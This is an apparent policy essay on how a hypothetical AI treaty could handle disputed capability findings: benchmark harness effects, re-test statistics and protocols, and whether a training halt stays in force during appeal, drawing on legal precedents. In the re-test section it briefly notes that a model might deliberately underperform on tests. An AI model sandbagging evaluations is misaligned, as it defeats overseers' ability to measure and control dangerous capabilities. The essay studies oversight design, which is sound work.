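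OpenAI had already complained about the official harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses with clear labels. Unlabelled results are easy to confuse, and TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the other harness.

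OpenAI wanted the higher score because it was selling the model. Under a treaty, a developer facing a halt would defend the plainer harness, and a rival state would cite OpenAI's article against it. The rival would have the better argument if the trigger concerns what a system can do, because anyone who uses the system seriously will turn its memory on. But if the parties had set the 50% trigger using scores from the plainer harness, switching later to the one with memory would in effect lower the trigger.

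### Different models and different tasks

Two testers may also disagree because they examine different models. Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* In August 2026, the company said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data and estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's technical documentation for Haiku 5.5 had put the figure at 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

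Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the threshold had apparently been crossed. There is some doubt because the interval extends well below two. METR also attributed only about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and was very unsure of that share, so the estimate of 1.9 is too high if the threshold counts only AI's contribution. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a separate company analysis, including where Anthropic stood against its own policy.

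The choice of tasks can matter even more. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented METR's latest evaluations of public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report by The Information, says that recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's own agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight. Under the invented trigger of 50% on long research tasks, the working-week result would point to a halt, but OpenAI's would not.

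Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such company data contradict METR's chart. The data do show that the chart is a poor guide to how agents perform in a company's daily work, but the two sets of figures measure different things. METR's time-horizon tasks have mostly been self-contained, with answers a computer can check. OpenAI's tasks come from its researchers' work. Its agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

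METR has also begun to test less tidy work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A trigger for "long research tasks" would therefore need an annex that lists which kinds of task count and in what proportions.

### What a second test adds

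Suppose the parties in the invented case have agreed on all this, so that chance is the only remaining source of doubt. The model had 13 successes in 20, but at least 15 are needed to keep the false-alarm rate below 5% for a model whose true success rate is exactly at the 50% trigger.

A model with a true rate of 65% completes 15 or more of 20 tasks only about 25% of the time, so the test misses it about three times in four. With the limit at 13, the test would catch it 60% of the time but would also wrongly halt 13% of models with a true rate of 50%. Moving the limit reduces one error only by increasing the other, so the testers need more tasks to reduce both.

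Suppose a second laboratory gives the model 20 new tasks and it again completes 13. Neither score is enough alone, but the combined score is 26 out of 40, and a model with a true rate of 50% would score that high only about 4% of the time. The table shows several rules the parties could use to combine two tests, and how often each would lead to a halt.

| Rule for ordering a halt | True rate 50% (false alarm) | True rate 65% (correct halt) |
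|---|---|---|
| One test, at least 15 of 20 | 2% | 25% |
| Two tests, at least 13 of 20 in each | 2% | 36% |
| Two tests, at least 15 of 20 in either | 4% | 43% |
| Two tests, at least 26 of 40 in total | 4% | 57% |
| Halt at 15 of 20. After 13 or 14, test again and halt at 26 of 40 in total | 4% | 49% |

Adding up the successes catches the most models for a given rate of false alarms. The last rule is nearly as good and requires much less testing, since even a model with a true rate of 65% would need a second test only about a third of the time.

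The percentages hold only if the parties chose the rule before the first test. Once the model has scored 13, it has a 13% chance of scoring at least 13 again if its true success rate is 50%. A developer could fairly object if the declaring body introduced the pooling rule after the first test.

The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent: for a model with a given true success rate, passing one task does not make passing another more likely. Suppose the second laboratory only reworded the first 20 tasks, and the model's result on each new version matched its result on the original. The score would again be 26 out of 40, but the second test would have added no information, and the chance of a false alarm would still be 13%. A second test, like an athlete's B sample, also can't correct a fault it shares with the first, such as a harness that discards the model's reasoning or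 a model that deliberately underperforms.

### A protocol for the re-test

Some objections don't need a re-test because reviewers can find the fault in the documents. METR (2026), for example, reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too small a sample and poorly framed questions. If the dispute is about what the model can do, reviewers will probably need new results, and the parties should have agreed in advance on how to produce them.

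| Step | Failure it prevents | How the failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model version | The laboratories test different models | Digital fingerprints of the two sets of weights differ |
| Agree scoring before the run | Each side picks the rule that favours it | The same attempts produce different totals |
| Use unseen tasks | The model remembers the answers | It does much better on old tasks than on new ones of equal difficulty |
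| Choose a second laboratory | The first testers repeat or defend their own mistake | Outsiders get a different score on the original tasks with the original set-up |
| Preserve logs | Nobody can find out why scores differ | Attempts are missing, or nobody can recalculate the total |
| Fix how results combine | One side keeps asking for tests until it likes the result | There are more tests than the plan allows, or results missing from the total |

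A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a model's weights, and it changes if anyone alters them. Testers who reach a model only over the internet can't see which weights are running, so somebody has to check the fingerprint on the developer's machines. The parties also need to keep the harness, the reasoning setting, the time limit and any safeguards the same. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of Sol and a "railfree" one, presumably with fewer safeguards. Anyone issuing a capability finding would have to state which version it covered.

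Before the new run, both sides could practise scoring old attempts and write down how they would treat each doubtful one. This would expose any disagreement about cheating before anyone knew which side it would help. If a computer can't check the answer, two people should grade each attempt separately, without knowing the first test's result.

New tasks may be harder or easier than the old ones. When METR (2026) revised its task collection in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. A declaring body could avoid much of this problem by writing, say, 60 tasks before the first test, drawing 20 at random, and locking away the rest for later disputes, so that both tests use the same pool. The pool also needs tasks that the model is likely to fail. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from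 5 to 66 hours, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper bound on its ability.

The parties could draw the second laboratory by lot from a list they had approved before any dispute. It should repeat a few of the original tasks with the original set-up before trying new ones. If its scores on those tasks differ from the first laboratory's, the new tasks are not the reason. Independence also requires more than separate funding. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for access to models and for computing credits, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The agreement should guarantee access, so that a developer can't exclude a laboratory whose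 last result it disliked.

Logs should record every instruction, action and answer, including failed and abandoned attempts. OpenAI's complaint about ARC-AGI-3 shows their value. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes its review of 160 replays and reasoning traces of two earlier models. OpenAI says this analysis inspired it to look at Sol's attempts, where it noticed the missing reasoning, which nobody could have inferred from a score of 7.8%.

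Without a fixed rule for combining results, the side that can ask for more tests has a large advantage. A model with a true rate of 65% scores below 13 about 40% of the time. If its developer could have three tests and rely on the lowest score, that score would be below 13 about 78% of the time.

The rule should also cover when not to pool results. Two tests of 20 tasks that measure the same true rate will differ by seven or more successes no more than about 4% of the time. If the first laboratory reports 13 successes and the second reports 6, reviewers should search the logs for a difference in set-up before adding the scores. If they can't find one, a third laboratory could run a final test under rules the parties have also fixed in advance.

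### Testing a dangerous or secret model

The second laboratory should also test the model on the developer's machines, to keep anyone from stealing the weights. Its staff would arrive with sealed tasks, check the fingerprint and watch the run. The machines should be offline, particularly in tests of hacking ability. The Indian Express notes that AI agents had already caused several serious hacking incidents in 2026.

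A government laboratory in the developer's home state, such as CAISI in the United States, may already have the clearances and legal power to gain access, but the rival state will suspect it of favoring a national champion. Staff from the declaring body would be more acceptable to the rival, but if they also ran the first test, they would be checking their own work.

An outside group such as METR could avoid both objections, but it currently works on terms the developer has agreed to. METR had access to Claude Opus 5.5 over the internet for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks (METR, 2026). Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR did not aim to check compliance with any threshold. In the Sol evaluation, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says the company's review did not change its conclusions,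 but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR had much better access for its November study of Anthropic, but the company then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason not to publish the details, but a weaker one for withholding them from a review body that works in private, unless some reviewers come from a rival state.

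Both sides might accept a mixed team. The home state's laboratory would operate the model, testers chosen by the review body would supply and score the tasks, and observers from the rival state would watch the fingerprint check and see the scores but not the dangerous output. The observers would still have to trust the testers' account of that output. For a capability as sensitive as weapons design, the testers could substitute a harmless task of similar difficulty, though the parties might then dispute whether success on it predicts success on the dangerous one.

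If a developer has not announced a model, outsiders may not know there is a version to preserve. Evaluators who work inside the company might know which versions exist before a dispute begins. They could then preserve the right one on the day someone lodges an appeal, as long as a different team runs the second test. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that Anthropic has committed to embedding outside evaluators and that OpenAI has announced it will allow at least some form of them.

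## Whether the halt stays in force during the appeal

A second laboratory may need weeks to repeat a test, and the appeal rules determine whether the developer can keep training the model during that time. If the agreement gives appeals *suspensive effect*, a decision does not apply while an appeal against it is pending, so the developer can lift the halt by appealing. Without suspensive effect, the halt continues unless the reviewers grant *interim measures*, which are temporary orders that last until they decide the appeal. A developer that can train during its appeal has a reason to contest every finding and prolong the case, while one under a halt wants a ruling as soon as possible, though its rivals may not.

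### Default rules in the EU and in aviation

The EU normally leaves a contested decision in force during a court challenge. Under its treaty, bringing a case before the Court of Justice does not suspend the contested act, but the judges can suspend it if they think the circumstances require it (EUR-Lex, *Article 278*, 2016). They can also order any necessary interim measures (EUR-Lex, *Article 279*, 2016). Lexgo's *EU General Court suspends State aid recovery* explains that decisions stay in force because EU law presumes the institutions' acts to be lawful. It describes a case in which Spain had to recover about €4.1 million in state aid from a football club, but a judge suspended the recovery after the club sued.

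The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, keeps some decisions in force during an appeal and suspends others. The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, decides disputes under the convention, and states can appeal to the International Court of Justice. Under Article 86, reproduced in ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a decision on whether an international airline is complying with the convention stays in effect during an appeal unless the Council decides otherwise. An appeal suspends any other decision. The article gives no reason for the difference, but one may be that an airline that breaks the rules could endanger passengers every day during an appeal, which can take years.

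Russia is probably benefiting from such a suspension in the dispute over Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which was shot down over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing 298 people. In its written decision of 30 June 2025, the Council found that Russia had broken the convention's ban on using weapons against civil aircraft. It ordered Russia, Australia and the Netherlands to begin good-faith negotiations on reparations immediately (Government of the Netherlands, *Russia responsible for downing of Flight MH17*). By 4 September, Australia and the Netherlands had asked Russia to start the negotiations, a minister told the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025). Russia appealed on 18 September. It argues that the convention does not apply to what states do in armed conflict (Pezzano, 2026, *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*).

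Article 86 makes no exception for orders to negotiate, so on its wording the appeal suspended this one. Russia filed its written case on 29 June 2026, according to TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*, a year after the Council had told the parties to start negotiating. In November Russia still planned to use the case to expose what it calls the investigators' bias, according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). The appeal gave Russia a lawful reason to wait, though Russia denies responsibility and might have ignored the order anyway.

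*The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction* (Foysal, 2025) points out that earlier appeals from the Council concerned only preliminary objections. Even those could take a long time. In 2017, Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft, and Qatar complained to the Council. The four states objected that the Council had no jurisdiction. *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council* records that the Council rejected the objection on 29 June 2018 without explanation. The four states appealed, and lost in July 2020. The Council had not ruled on the closures in the meantime.

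In *Coercive Diplomacy in the Skies*, Garcia and Almond (2022) recommend that ICAO add provisional measures to its procedure to contain the harm from such conflicts at once. An ICAO working group on the dispute rules has listed provisional measures as a subject that needs further consideration.

A halt on training resembles the decision about an airline, because the activity could do damage if it continued during the appeal. An AI agreement would need an explicit rule that a halt stays in force until the appeal is decided. If the agreement copied Article 86 unchanged, a halt would count as "any other matter", and the developer's home state could suspend it by appealing. The WTO has a similar weakness, since an appeal stops its members from adopting a panel's ruling.

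### What an applicant must show

If the halt stays in force by default, the developer will ask the reviewers to suspend it. An EU judge would grant this only if the developer met three conditions.

The developer must have a prima facie case, meaning at least one argument serious enough to need a full examination. The three leaked tasks would probably meet this test, particularly because the declaring body had dismissed them in one sentence.

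The applicant must also show urgency, meaning that it will suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. Many applicants fail this test. EU judges normally treat a financial loss as reparable, since the money can be paid back later, unless the loss threatens the company's survival or would permanently damage its market position. France failed to show urgency in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *French Republic v European Commission* (2014), a dispute over an order to recover state aid. France had not yet taken any compulsory measures to recover the money.

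Finally, the judge weighs the developer's interest in a suspension against the interests the decision protects. A developer with a good argument and a real risk of collapse could still lose at this step if the model might help someone build a weapon. *The availability of interim measures before the General Court*, an article in the Common Market Law Review, calls the EU conditions strict but finds that courts have recently interpreted them more flexibly.

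The International Court of Justice hears only states, so the home state would have to apply. The Court can order measures only if it appears to have jurisdiction over the dispute and the rights the state claims are at least plausible. The measures requested must be linked to those rights, and the rights must face a real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice before the final judgment. Any measures the Court orders are legally binding.

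The Court can refuse a request solely because the claimed right is not plausible. Equatorial Guinea asked the Court to protect its claim to a building that France had confiscated. The Court refused on 12 September 2025 because Equatorial Guinea had not shown a plausible right to the building's return under the treaty provision it relied on, according to CIL's *The ICT Bulletin Issue 2* (2025). A home state would similarly have to point to a provision that a mistaken halt would breach. If the agreement protected states only against findings made in bad faith, an honest scoring error would not be enough.

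The Court's test is poorly suited to an AI agreement because it has no separate step for weighing the two sides' interests. The home state could argue that no judgment can restore a lost lead, and the reviewers would have no explicit instruction to consider what the model might do during the appeal. The EU test includes that question, but its strict view of financial loss would leave most large developers under a halt even when the finding looked weak.

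A temporary order also needs its own justification. While the European Commission was investigating whether some Hungarian measures were state aid, it ordered the government to suspend them. In June 2020 the Court of Justice annulled the orders because the Commission had not properly justified them, according to Lexxion's *The Commission Must Act in Accordance with the Principle of Proportionality*. By the same logic, a declaring body that wants a halt to apply immediately should explain both why it thinks the model has met the trigger and why the halt can't wait for the appeal.

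### A suspension lifted and a violation found

In Kamila Valieva's case, reviewers lifted a restriction and the original suspicion turned out to be right. The Russian skater gave a urine sample on 25 December 2021, but the laboratory in Stockholm did not report the result until the Winter Olympics had begun. On 7 February 2022 she helped her team win gold. The next day Russia's anti-doping agency told her that the sample was positive and suspended her, according to the timeline published by CAS. The agency's disciplinary committee lifted the suspension a day later.

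WADA, the International Olympic Committee and the skating federation appealed to a special CAS panel at the Games, but the panel let her compete. NBC Sports reports that it relied largely on the laboratory's "untenable delay" and took no position on whether she had broken the rules. The panel also thought that missing the Olympics would do her irreparable harm. She led after the first part of the individual event and finished fourth.

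The main case took almost two more years. In January 2024, a different CAS panel found that Valieva had committed an anti-doping rule violation and banned her for four years from the date of the sample, according to CAS's *Kamila Valieva Is Found to Have Committed an Anti-Doping Rule Violation* (2024). The South China Morning Post's *Figure skater Kamila Valieva banned for doping, Russians lose Olympic gold* reported that the ruling in effect took the gold from the Russian team.

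The first panel was not clearly wrong. The team gold came before the suspension, so lifting the suspension affected only the individual event, in which she won no medal. The organisers had also postponed the team medal ceremony. If she had won again, they could have corrected the results later, though the skaters behind her would have suffered some harm. If the suspension had stayed in force and proved wrong, the 15-year-old would have missed the individual event, and no later ruling could have changed that.

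Wrongly lifting the restriction on an AI model may be the mistake that nobody can undo. A developer can delete an improved model after losing its appeal, but it can't recover stolen copies, reverse an attack the model has carried out, or forget how it made the improvement.

### Comparing the cost of the two mistakes

A simple rule can compare the two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the finding is right. Let *H* be the expected harm from continuing to train during the appeal if it is right, and *C* the cost of halting during the appeal if it is wrong. Lifting the halt has an expected cost of *p* × *H*, and keeping it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. The reviewers should therefore keep the halt if:

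*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

The American judge Richard Posner proposed essentially the same formula for injunctions in 1986, in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products*. A dissenting judge objected to reducing a complex area of law to simple mathematics.

Suppose *p* is 0.6 and a halt costs the developer $50 million a day for 30 days. *C* is then $1.5 billion, and the expected cost of a mistaken halt is 0.4 × $1.5 billion, or $600 million. Dividing this by 0.6 gives a break-even *H* of $1 billion. If the reviewers estimate that *H* for another month of training is higher than that, they should keep the halt.

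*H* covers only the additional harm from the month of training. Any danger from the existing model would remain during a training halt, so the reviewers shouldn't count it. *C* should include losses to both the developer and its customers.

The break-even figure depends heavily on *p*. If we again treat all true rates as equally likely at the start, *p* in the invented case is about 0.9 for the score of 13 out of 20 and about 0.76 for 10 out of 17, the score without the leaked tasks. The table uses the same illustrative $1.5 billion for *C*.

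| Basis for *p* | *p* | Halt stays if *H* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own estimate | 0.2 | $6 billion |
| Worked example above | 0.6 | $1 billion |
| 10 of 17, without the leaked tasks | 0.76 | About $470 million |
| 13 of 20 | 0.9 | About $170 million |

If the harm and the cost both build up evenly, the length of the appeal doesn't affect whether to keep the halt. At *p* = 0.6, the reviewers would keep it if they expected over $33 million of harm a day. But harm is unlikely to build up evenly. A slightly better model may add little danger in the first week and a great deal in the tenth, so the case for keeping the halt could become stronger as the appeal goes on.

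The rule works badly when the possible harm is enormous and irreversible. If the expected damage from another month of training were $500 billion, the reviewers would keep the halt even if the finding had only a 1% chance of being right. Some people would accept that result, but it would make the evidence almost irrelevant, and a declaring body could keep any model halted by describing a large enough disaster. The parties could prevent this by setting a minimum *p*, below which the reviewers must lift the halt.

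The two sides will also dispute the probability. A developer that puts *p* at 0.2 and a rival state that puts it at 0.9 would disagree about whether to keep the halt in force for any *H* between about $170 million and $6 billion. Statistics can settle only part of this dispute, because the figures of 76% and 90% hold only if the test itself was sound. The reviewers will not yet have heard the full case, so they can only estimate *p* roughly.

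If a rival that is still training will reach the same capability within a month anyway, the halt prevents less harm and the halted developer loses more of its lead. Under the formula, both effects count towards lifting the halt. But if it is lifted, the rival could cite the first developer's training as a reason to escape its own halt. When deciding whether to lift a halt, reviewers should disregard any training that breaks the agreement and treat it as a separate violation.

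The formula is most useful for making each side state its assumptions. For a halt on training, the EU default seems safer than automatically suspending the halt, as long as reviewers can lift a poorly supported halt without requiring proof that the developer is about to collapse.

### Between a full halt and none

Some designs make a mistaken halt cheaper. During training, developers regularly save *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights and the other data needed to resume. A developer that stops at a checkpoint loses time but keeps its work. Suppose it can also cut its loss from $50 million a day to $20 million by using its computers for other permitted projects. At *p* = 0.6, the break-even *H* then falls from $1 billion to $400 million, so the reviewers could justify the halt more easily.

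The saved checkpoint can also serve as the frozen version for a re-test. But the developer might copy it to another data centre and continue training there. A digital fingerprint would identify the original but would not show what happened to the copy, so inspectors would also need to monitor the developer's other large computers.

The agreement could instead make a halt lapse unless the reviewers confirm it, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does with emergency changes to its compute limits. In the illustration, a thirty-day limit would cap the cost of a mistaken halt at $1.5 billion if the reviewers did not confirm it. But it would also give the developer a reason to hand over its logs slowly, and its home state a reason to delay visas for the testers. The thirty-day count should therefore pause whenever either of them withholds access. It should also pause while the review body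 has too few members to sit, because otherwise a state could end the halt on its own developer by blocking appointments.

The declaring body could have the power to suspend its own halt, which would be useful if serious doubts arose before the reviewers met. The European Central Bank has a similar power over its decisions on banks. According to Better Regulation (2014), it can write a suspension into the decision itself or, in some cases, grant one at the request of the decision's addressee. A body that is confident in its finding will rarely use this power, so the developer would still need access to the reviewers.

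Allowing some work to continue under inspection works best when the parties can separate the dangerous activity from the rest. A halted developer could keep studying its model, repairing safeguards and serving existing customers, as long as it did not make the model more capable. The US government made a similar compromise in the Fable dispute when it let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again while Fable 5 stayed restricted.

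Letting the training itself continue under inspection is riskier. Inspectors could test the model every few days and stop the run if it improved, but they would struggle to notice small improvements. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the model's true success rate from 50% to 55%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they would need about 1,200 separate tasks in each test. A test of 20 tasks would reveal only a large improvement, and by then the developer would already have the stronger model.

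Compensation lets the halt continue and shifts the cost of a mistake away from the developer. If the reviewers overturned the finding after 30 days, the developer in the illustration would receive up to $1.5 billion. The money would not restore its lead. A declaring body that had to pay from its own budget might also hesitate to halt a dangerous model, though a fund that all the parties paid into would reduce that reluctance. The fund would also make an early suspension of the halt harder to obtain under the EU test, because a loss that the fund can repay is usually not irreparable.

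## Deadlines for an urgent appeal

If the halt stays in force during the appeal, each extra day costs the developer in the invented case $50 million, so the agreement should also limit how long the reviewers can take. A written limit may not be enough. The WTO's rules allow 90 days for an appeal, but by 2017 appeals took more than seven months on average. Some other forums rule within a month, or even a day, mostly by leaving the hardest questions for later.

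### The WTO's 90-day limit

Under WTO rules, the Appellate Body generally has 60 days to decide an appeal and "in no case" more than 90 (Cato Institute, 2019). Pauwelyn and Zhang calculated in *Busier Than Ever* (2018) that appeals took an average of 60 days in 1996 and 223 in 2017. A report issued in March 2018 had taken 395 days, and by the end of April another appeal had been pending for 564 days.

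The disputes had become more complicated. The average number of separate claims per dispute rose from 8 for those filed between 1995 and 2000 to 23 for those filed between 2009 and 2013. The Appellate Body was also short of members. Three of its seven part-time seats were vacant by April 2018, and each appeal needed three members. The WTO more than doubled its legal staff between 2000 and 2017, but the number of appeal reports per year fell from 13 to 6.

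Much of the delay was time spent waiting for a hearing. An appeal over Indonesian import licences took 265 days. The parties filed all their written arguments within 22 days, then waited more than five months for a hearing. The report came 72 days after the hearing. Without the wait, the appeal would have taken about 94 days.

The United States told other members in June 2018 that the Appellate Body had no discretion to exceed the 90-day limit (USTR's *U.S. Statement Under Item 5 at the June 22, 2018, DSB Meeting* (2018)). But the rule leaves the status of a late report undefined, and lawyers have asked whether members still have to accept one under reverse consensus. The delay helped whichever government had lost before the panel, because the panel's ruling had no effect during the appeal and, as Pauwelyn and Zhang note, WTO remedies don't compensate for harm done while a case is pending.

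### Forums that can rule within a month

The shortest limit for a full ruling applies at the Olympics. Under the rules in CAS's *Ad Hoc Division*, a panel must decide within 24 hours of receiving an application, although the division's president can extend this in exceptional cases. The arbitrators must be at the Games and available at any time. The president picks the panel from a published list, so the parties don't spend days nominating arbitrators. The parties present all their evidence and witnesses at a single hearing, usually held by video, and the panel can announce its decision before giving its reasons, which are normally brief.

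This takes a lot of staff for a few weeks' work. ArbitralWomen's *The CAS Ad Hoc Division* describes twelve arbitrators at one Games, with support from lawyers and secretaries, plus six more arbitrators for doping cases. CAS does not appear to publish figures on how often its panels meet the limit. Hall & Wilcox's *Milano Cortina 2026 Winter Olympics* describes a ruling within 24 hours as possible in urgent cases, which suggests many take longer.

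The Olympic panels have little time to gather evidence. The panel that let Kamila Valieva skate left the doping charge to a case that took almost two more years. A panel can also refer a difficult case to the ordinary CAS procedure and order temporary relief until that procedure ends. An AI review body could decide in a day or two whether a halt should continue for now, but that would hardly be enough time to find out whether test tasks had leaked.

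The procedure for detained ships is slightly slower. A state that detains a foreign fishing vessel must often release it once the owner posts a reasonable bond, which is money held as security. If the state refuses, the ship's home state can apply to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). According to ITLOS's *Prompt Release of Vessels and Crews*, the tribunal puts such cases ahead of all others. It holds a hearing within 15 days, normally gives each side one day to present its case, and delivers judgment within 14 days of the hearing.

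The tribunal has mostly kept to about a month. The *Volga* case took 21 days and the *Grand Prince* and *Juno Trader* cases took 30 each, according to the dates in *International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Japan applied on 6 July 2007 for Russia to release two ships (Lathrop, 2007), and the tribunal ruled on both 31 days later. In the *Tomimaru* case, one of the two, the hearing ended on 23 July and the judges took the full 14 days to rule (dates from ITLOS, *The "Tomimaru" Case (Japan v. Russian Federation), Prompt Release*).

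The judges can work this fast because they decide only whether to release the ship and how large the bond should be. National courts decide whether the crew fished illegally. The same tribunal takes much longer to settle a whole dispute. It heard arguments about another detained ship, the *Heroic Idun*, in October 2025, and *International tribunal case clarifies anti-piracy endorsement powers*, by Gunn and Cyrson, reports that it gave judgment on 27 May 2026. The bond also makes a mistaken release less harmful, since the detaining state still has the money, but no sum of money would give similar protection against a dangerous model.

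The tribunal's original deadlines were even shorter. In March 2001 it extended the time before the hearing from 10 days to 15 and the time for the judgment from 10 days to 14. It also moved the detaining state's deadline for filing a response from 24 hours before the hearing to 96 hours before. ITLOS's *Two Articles of the Rules of the Tribunal Amended* (2001) explains that experience had shown both sides and the judges needed slightly more time. An AI review body should have the same power to adjust its timetable, but should not use it during a case.

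In commercial arbitration, just forming a tribunal can take longer than a whole prompt-release case. It takes about three months on average even under the expedited procedure of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), according to HSF Kramer's *A faster path to resolution* (2026). The ICC therefore lets a party ask for an emergency arbitrator, who should issue a temporary order within 15 days of receiving the file. White & Case's *ICC Task Force Emergency Arbitrator Proceedings Releases Findings* reports that the ICC's president decided within 24 hours whether each of the first 80 applications could proceed.

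Those applications led to 70 orders, of which 33 met the limit, 32 came between day 16 and day 19, and 5 came later, according to ICC's *Emergency Arbitrator Proceedings* (2019). The slowest took 30 days. The arbitrators made only provisional findings, which did not bind the later tribunal. Most worked from short written arguments, often with a hearing by telephone, and the parties filed expert reports in only three cases. An appeal against a capability finding would depend much more on experts.

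The ICC also observed that an applicant can prepare at leisure and then leave its opponent only a few days to answer. In an AI appeal, the declaring body has this advantage, because it may have spent weeks on its evaluation before ordering the halt. A short deadline is fair to the developer only if it receives the test records on the first day.

The shortest limit is in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state can demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another state, and the Executive Council of the organisation that runs the convention then has 12 hours to stop it. Stopping it takes a three-quarter majority, according to OPCW's *Executive Council*. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead without a vote or a written judgment. The Council has no time to examine the evidence, but it only needs to reject requests that are plainly abusive. No state appears to have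 ever requested a challenge inspection, so the 12-hour limit is untested.

### When the reviewers miss a deadline

A deadline puts little pressure on anyone unless the agreement specifies what happens when the deadline passes. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the 36-hour and 5-day limits bind the accused state but not the Council. The table shows the main choices for an appeal against a halt.

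| If the reviewers miss the deadline | Who benefits | Who has a reason to delay |
|---|---|---|
| The finding stands | States that want the halt to continue | The declaring body and the rival state |
| The finding lapses | The developer and its home state | The developer and its home state |
| The case passes to another body | Whoever expects a better result there | The same side |

Another draft AI treaty, on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses opposite defaults within its Article IV. One applies to planned training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, which a state must report to an international agency before they begin. If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the run counts as approved. This favours the developer, because an overworked or obstructive agency can't block a run by ignoring the report.

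The protection is weak, however, because the agency can extend the period by giving notice that it needs more time, and the article doesn't limit the number of extensions. Silence therefore counts as approval only if the agency fails to send a notice. A state can appeal against excessive delay to the agency's Director or to the Executive Council, but the article sets no deadline for them to answer. An applicant could wait for months without receiving a refusal that it can challenge.

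Once a run has begun, the default favours the agency. It can pause the run with no time limit, as the technical body can in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and the developer needs a positive decision to resume. There is reason to treat a planned run differently, since it has not yet shown any sign of danger. But the agency could leave a mistaken pause in place by never looking at the case again.

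Passing the case to another body avoids automatically rewarding either side. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state whose doubts about another's compliance remain unresolved after 60 days can request a special session of the conference of all parties. But new decision-makers need time to learn the case, and a conference of governments is poorly suited to settling a dispute about test scores. For an AI appeal, reserve reviewers who had followed the case from the start would be better.

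Reviewers can also face penalties for delay. In 2025 the ICC cut arbitrators' fees in 47 ordinary cases with significant and unjustified delays, according to Aceris Law's *What the ICC's 2025 Statistics Tell Us* (2026). Even so, only 51% of draft final awards in ordinary cases arrived within the expected time. In expedited cases, 65% of final awards met the six-month limit. Fee cuts don't help either party win, but they may encourage reviewers to rush a difficult decision, and they are unfair when a party caused the delay.

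The reviewers could instead set the default for each case in their interim ruling. The halt would lapse on the final deadline unless the reviewers confirmed it if the developer's objections looked strong, and would stand until the decision if those objections looked weak. Before the appeal began, neither side could then be sure that delay would help it win, though both would have more at stake in the interim ruling, which would be made within days.

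### What rivals can gain during an appeal

A few months matter more in AI than in most trade disputes. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. If that pace holds, the growth over an appeal of *t* days is:

growth = 2^(*t* / 122)

Here 122 is the number of days in four months. For a 90-day appeal the result is about 1.7, so if the best models at the start could complete ten-hour tasks, the best models at the end could complete tasks of about 17 hours. The table applies the formula to several of the deadlines and records above and adds the cost to the developer at $50 million a day.

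| Length of appeal | Where it comes from | Growth in task length across the field | Cost of the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | CAS limit at the Olympics | 1.01 times | $50 million |
| 15 days | ICC limit for emergency orders | 1.09 times | $750 million |
| 30 days | Typical prompt-release case | 1.2 times | $1.5 billion |
| 90 days | WTO limit | 1.7 times | $4.5 billion |
| 223 days | WTO average in 2017 | 3.6 times | About $11 billion |

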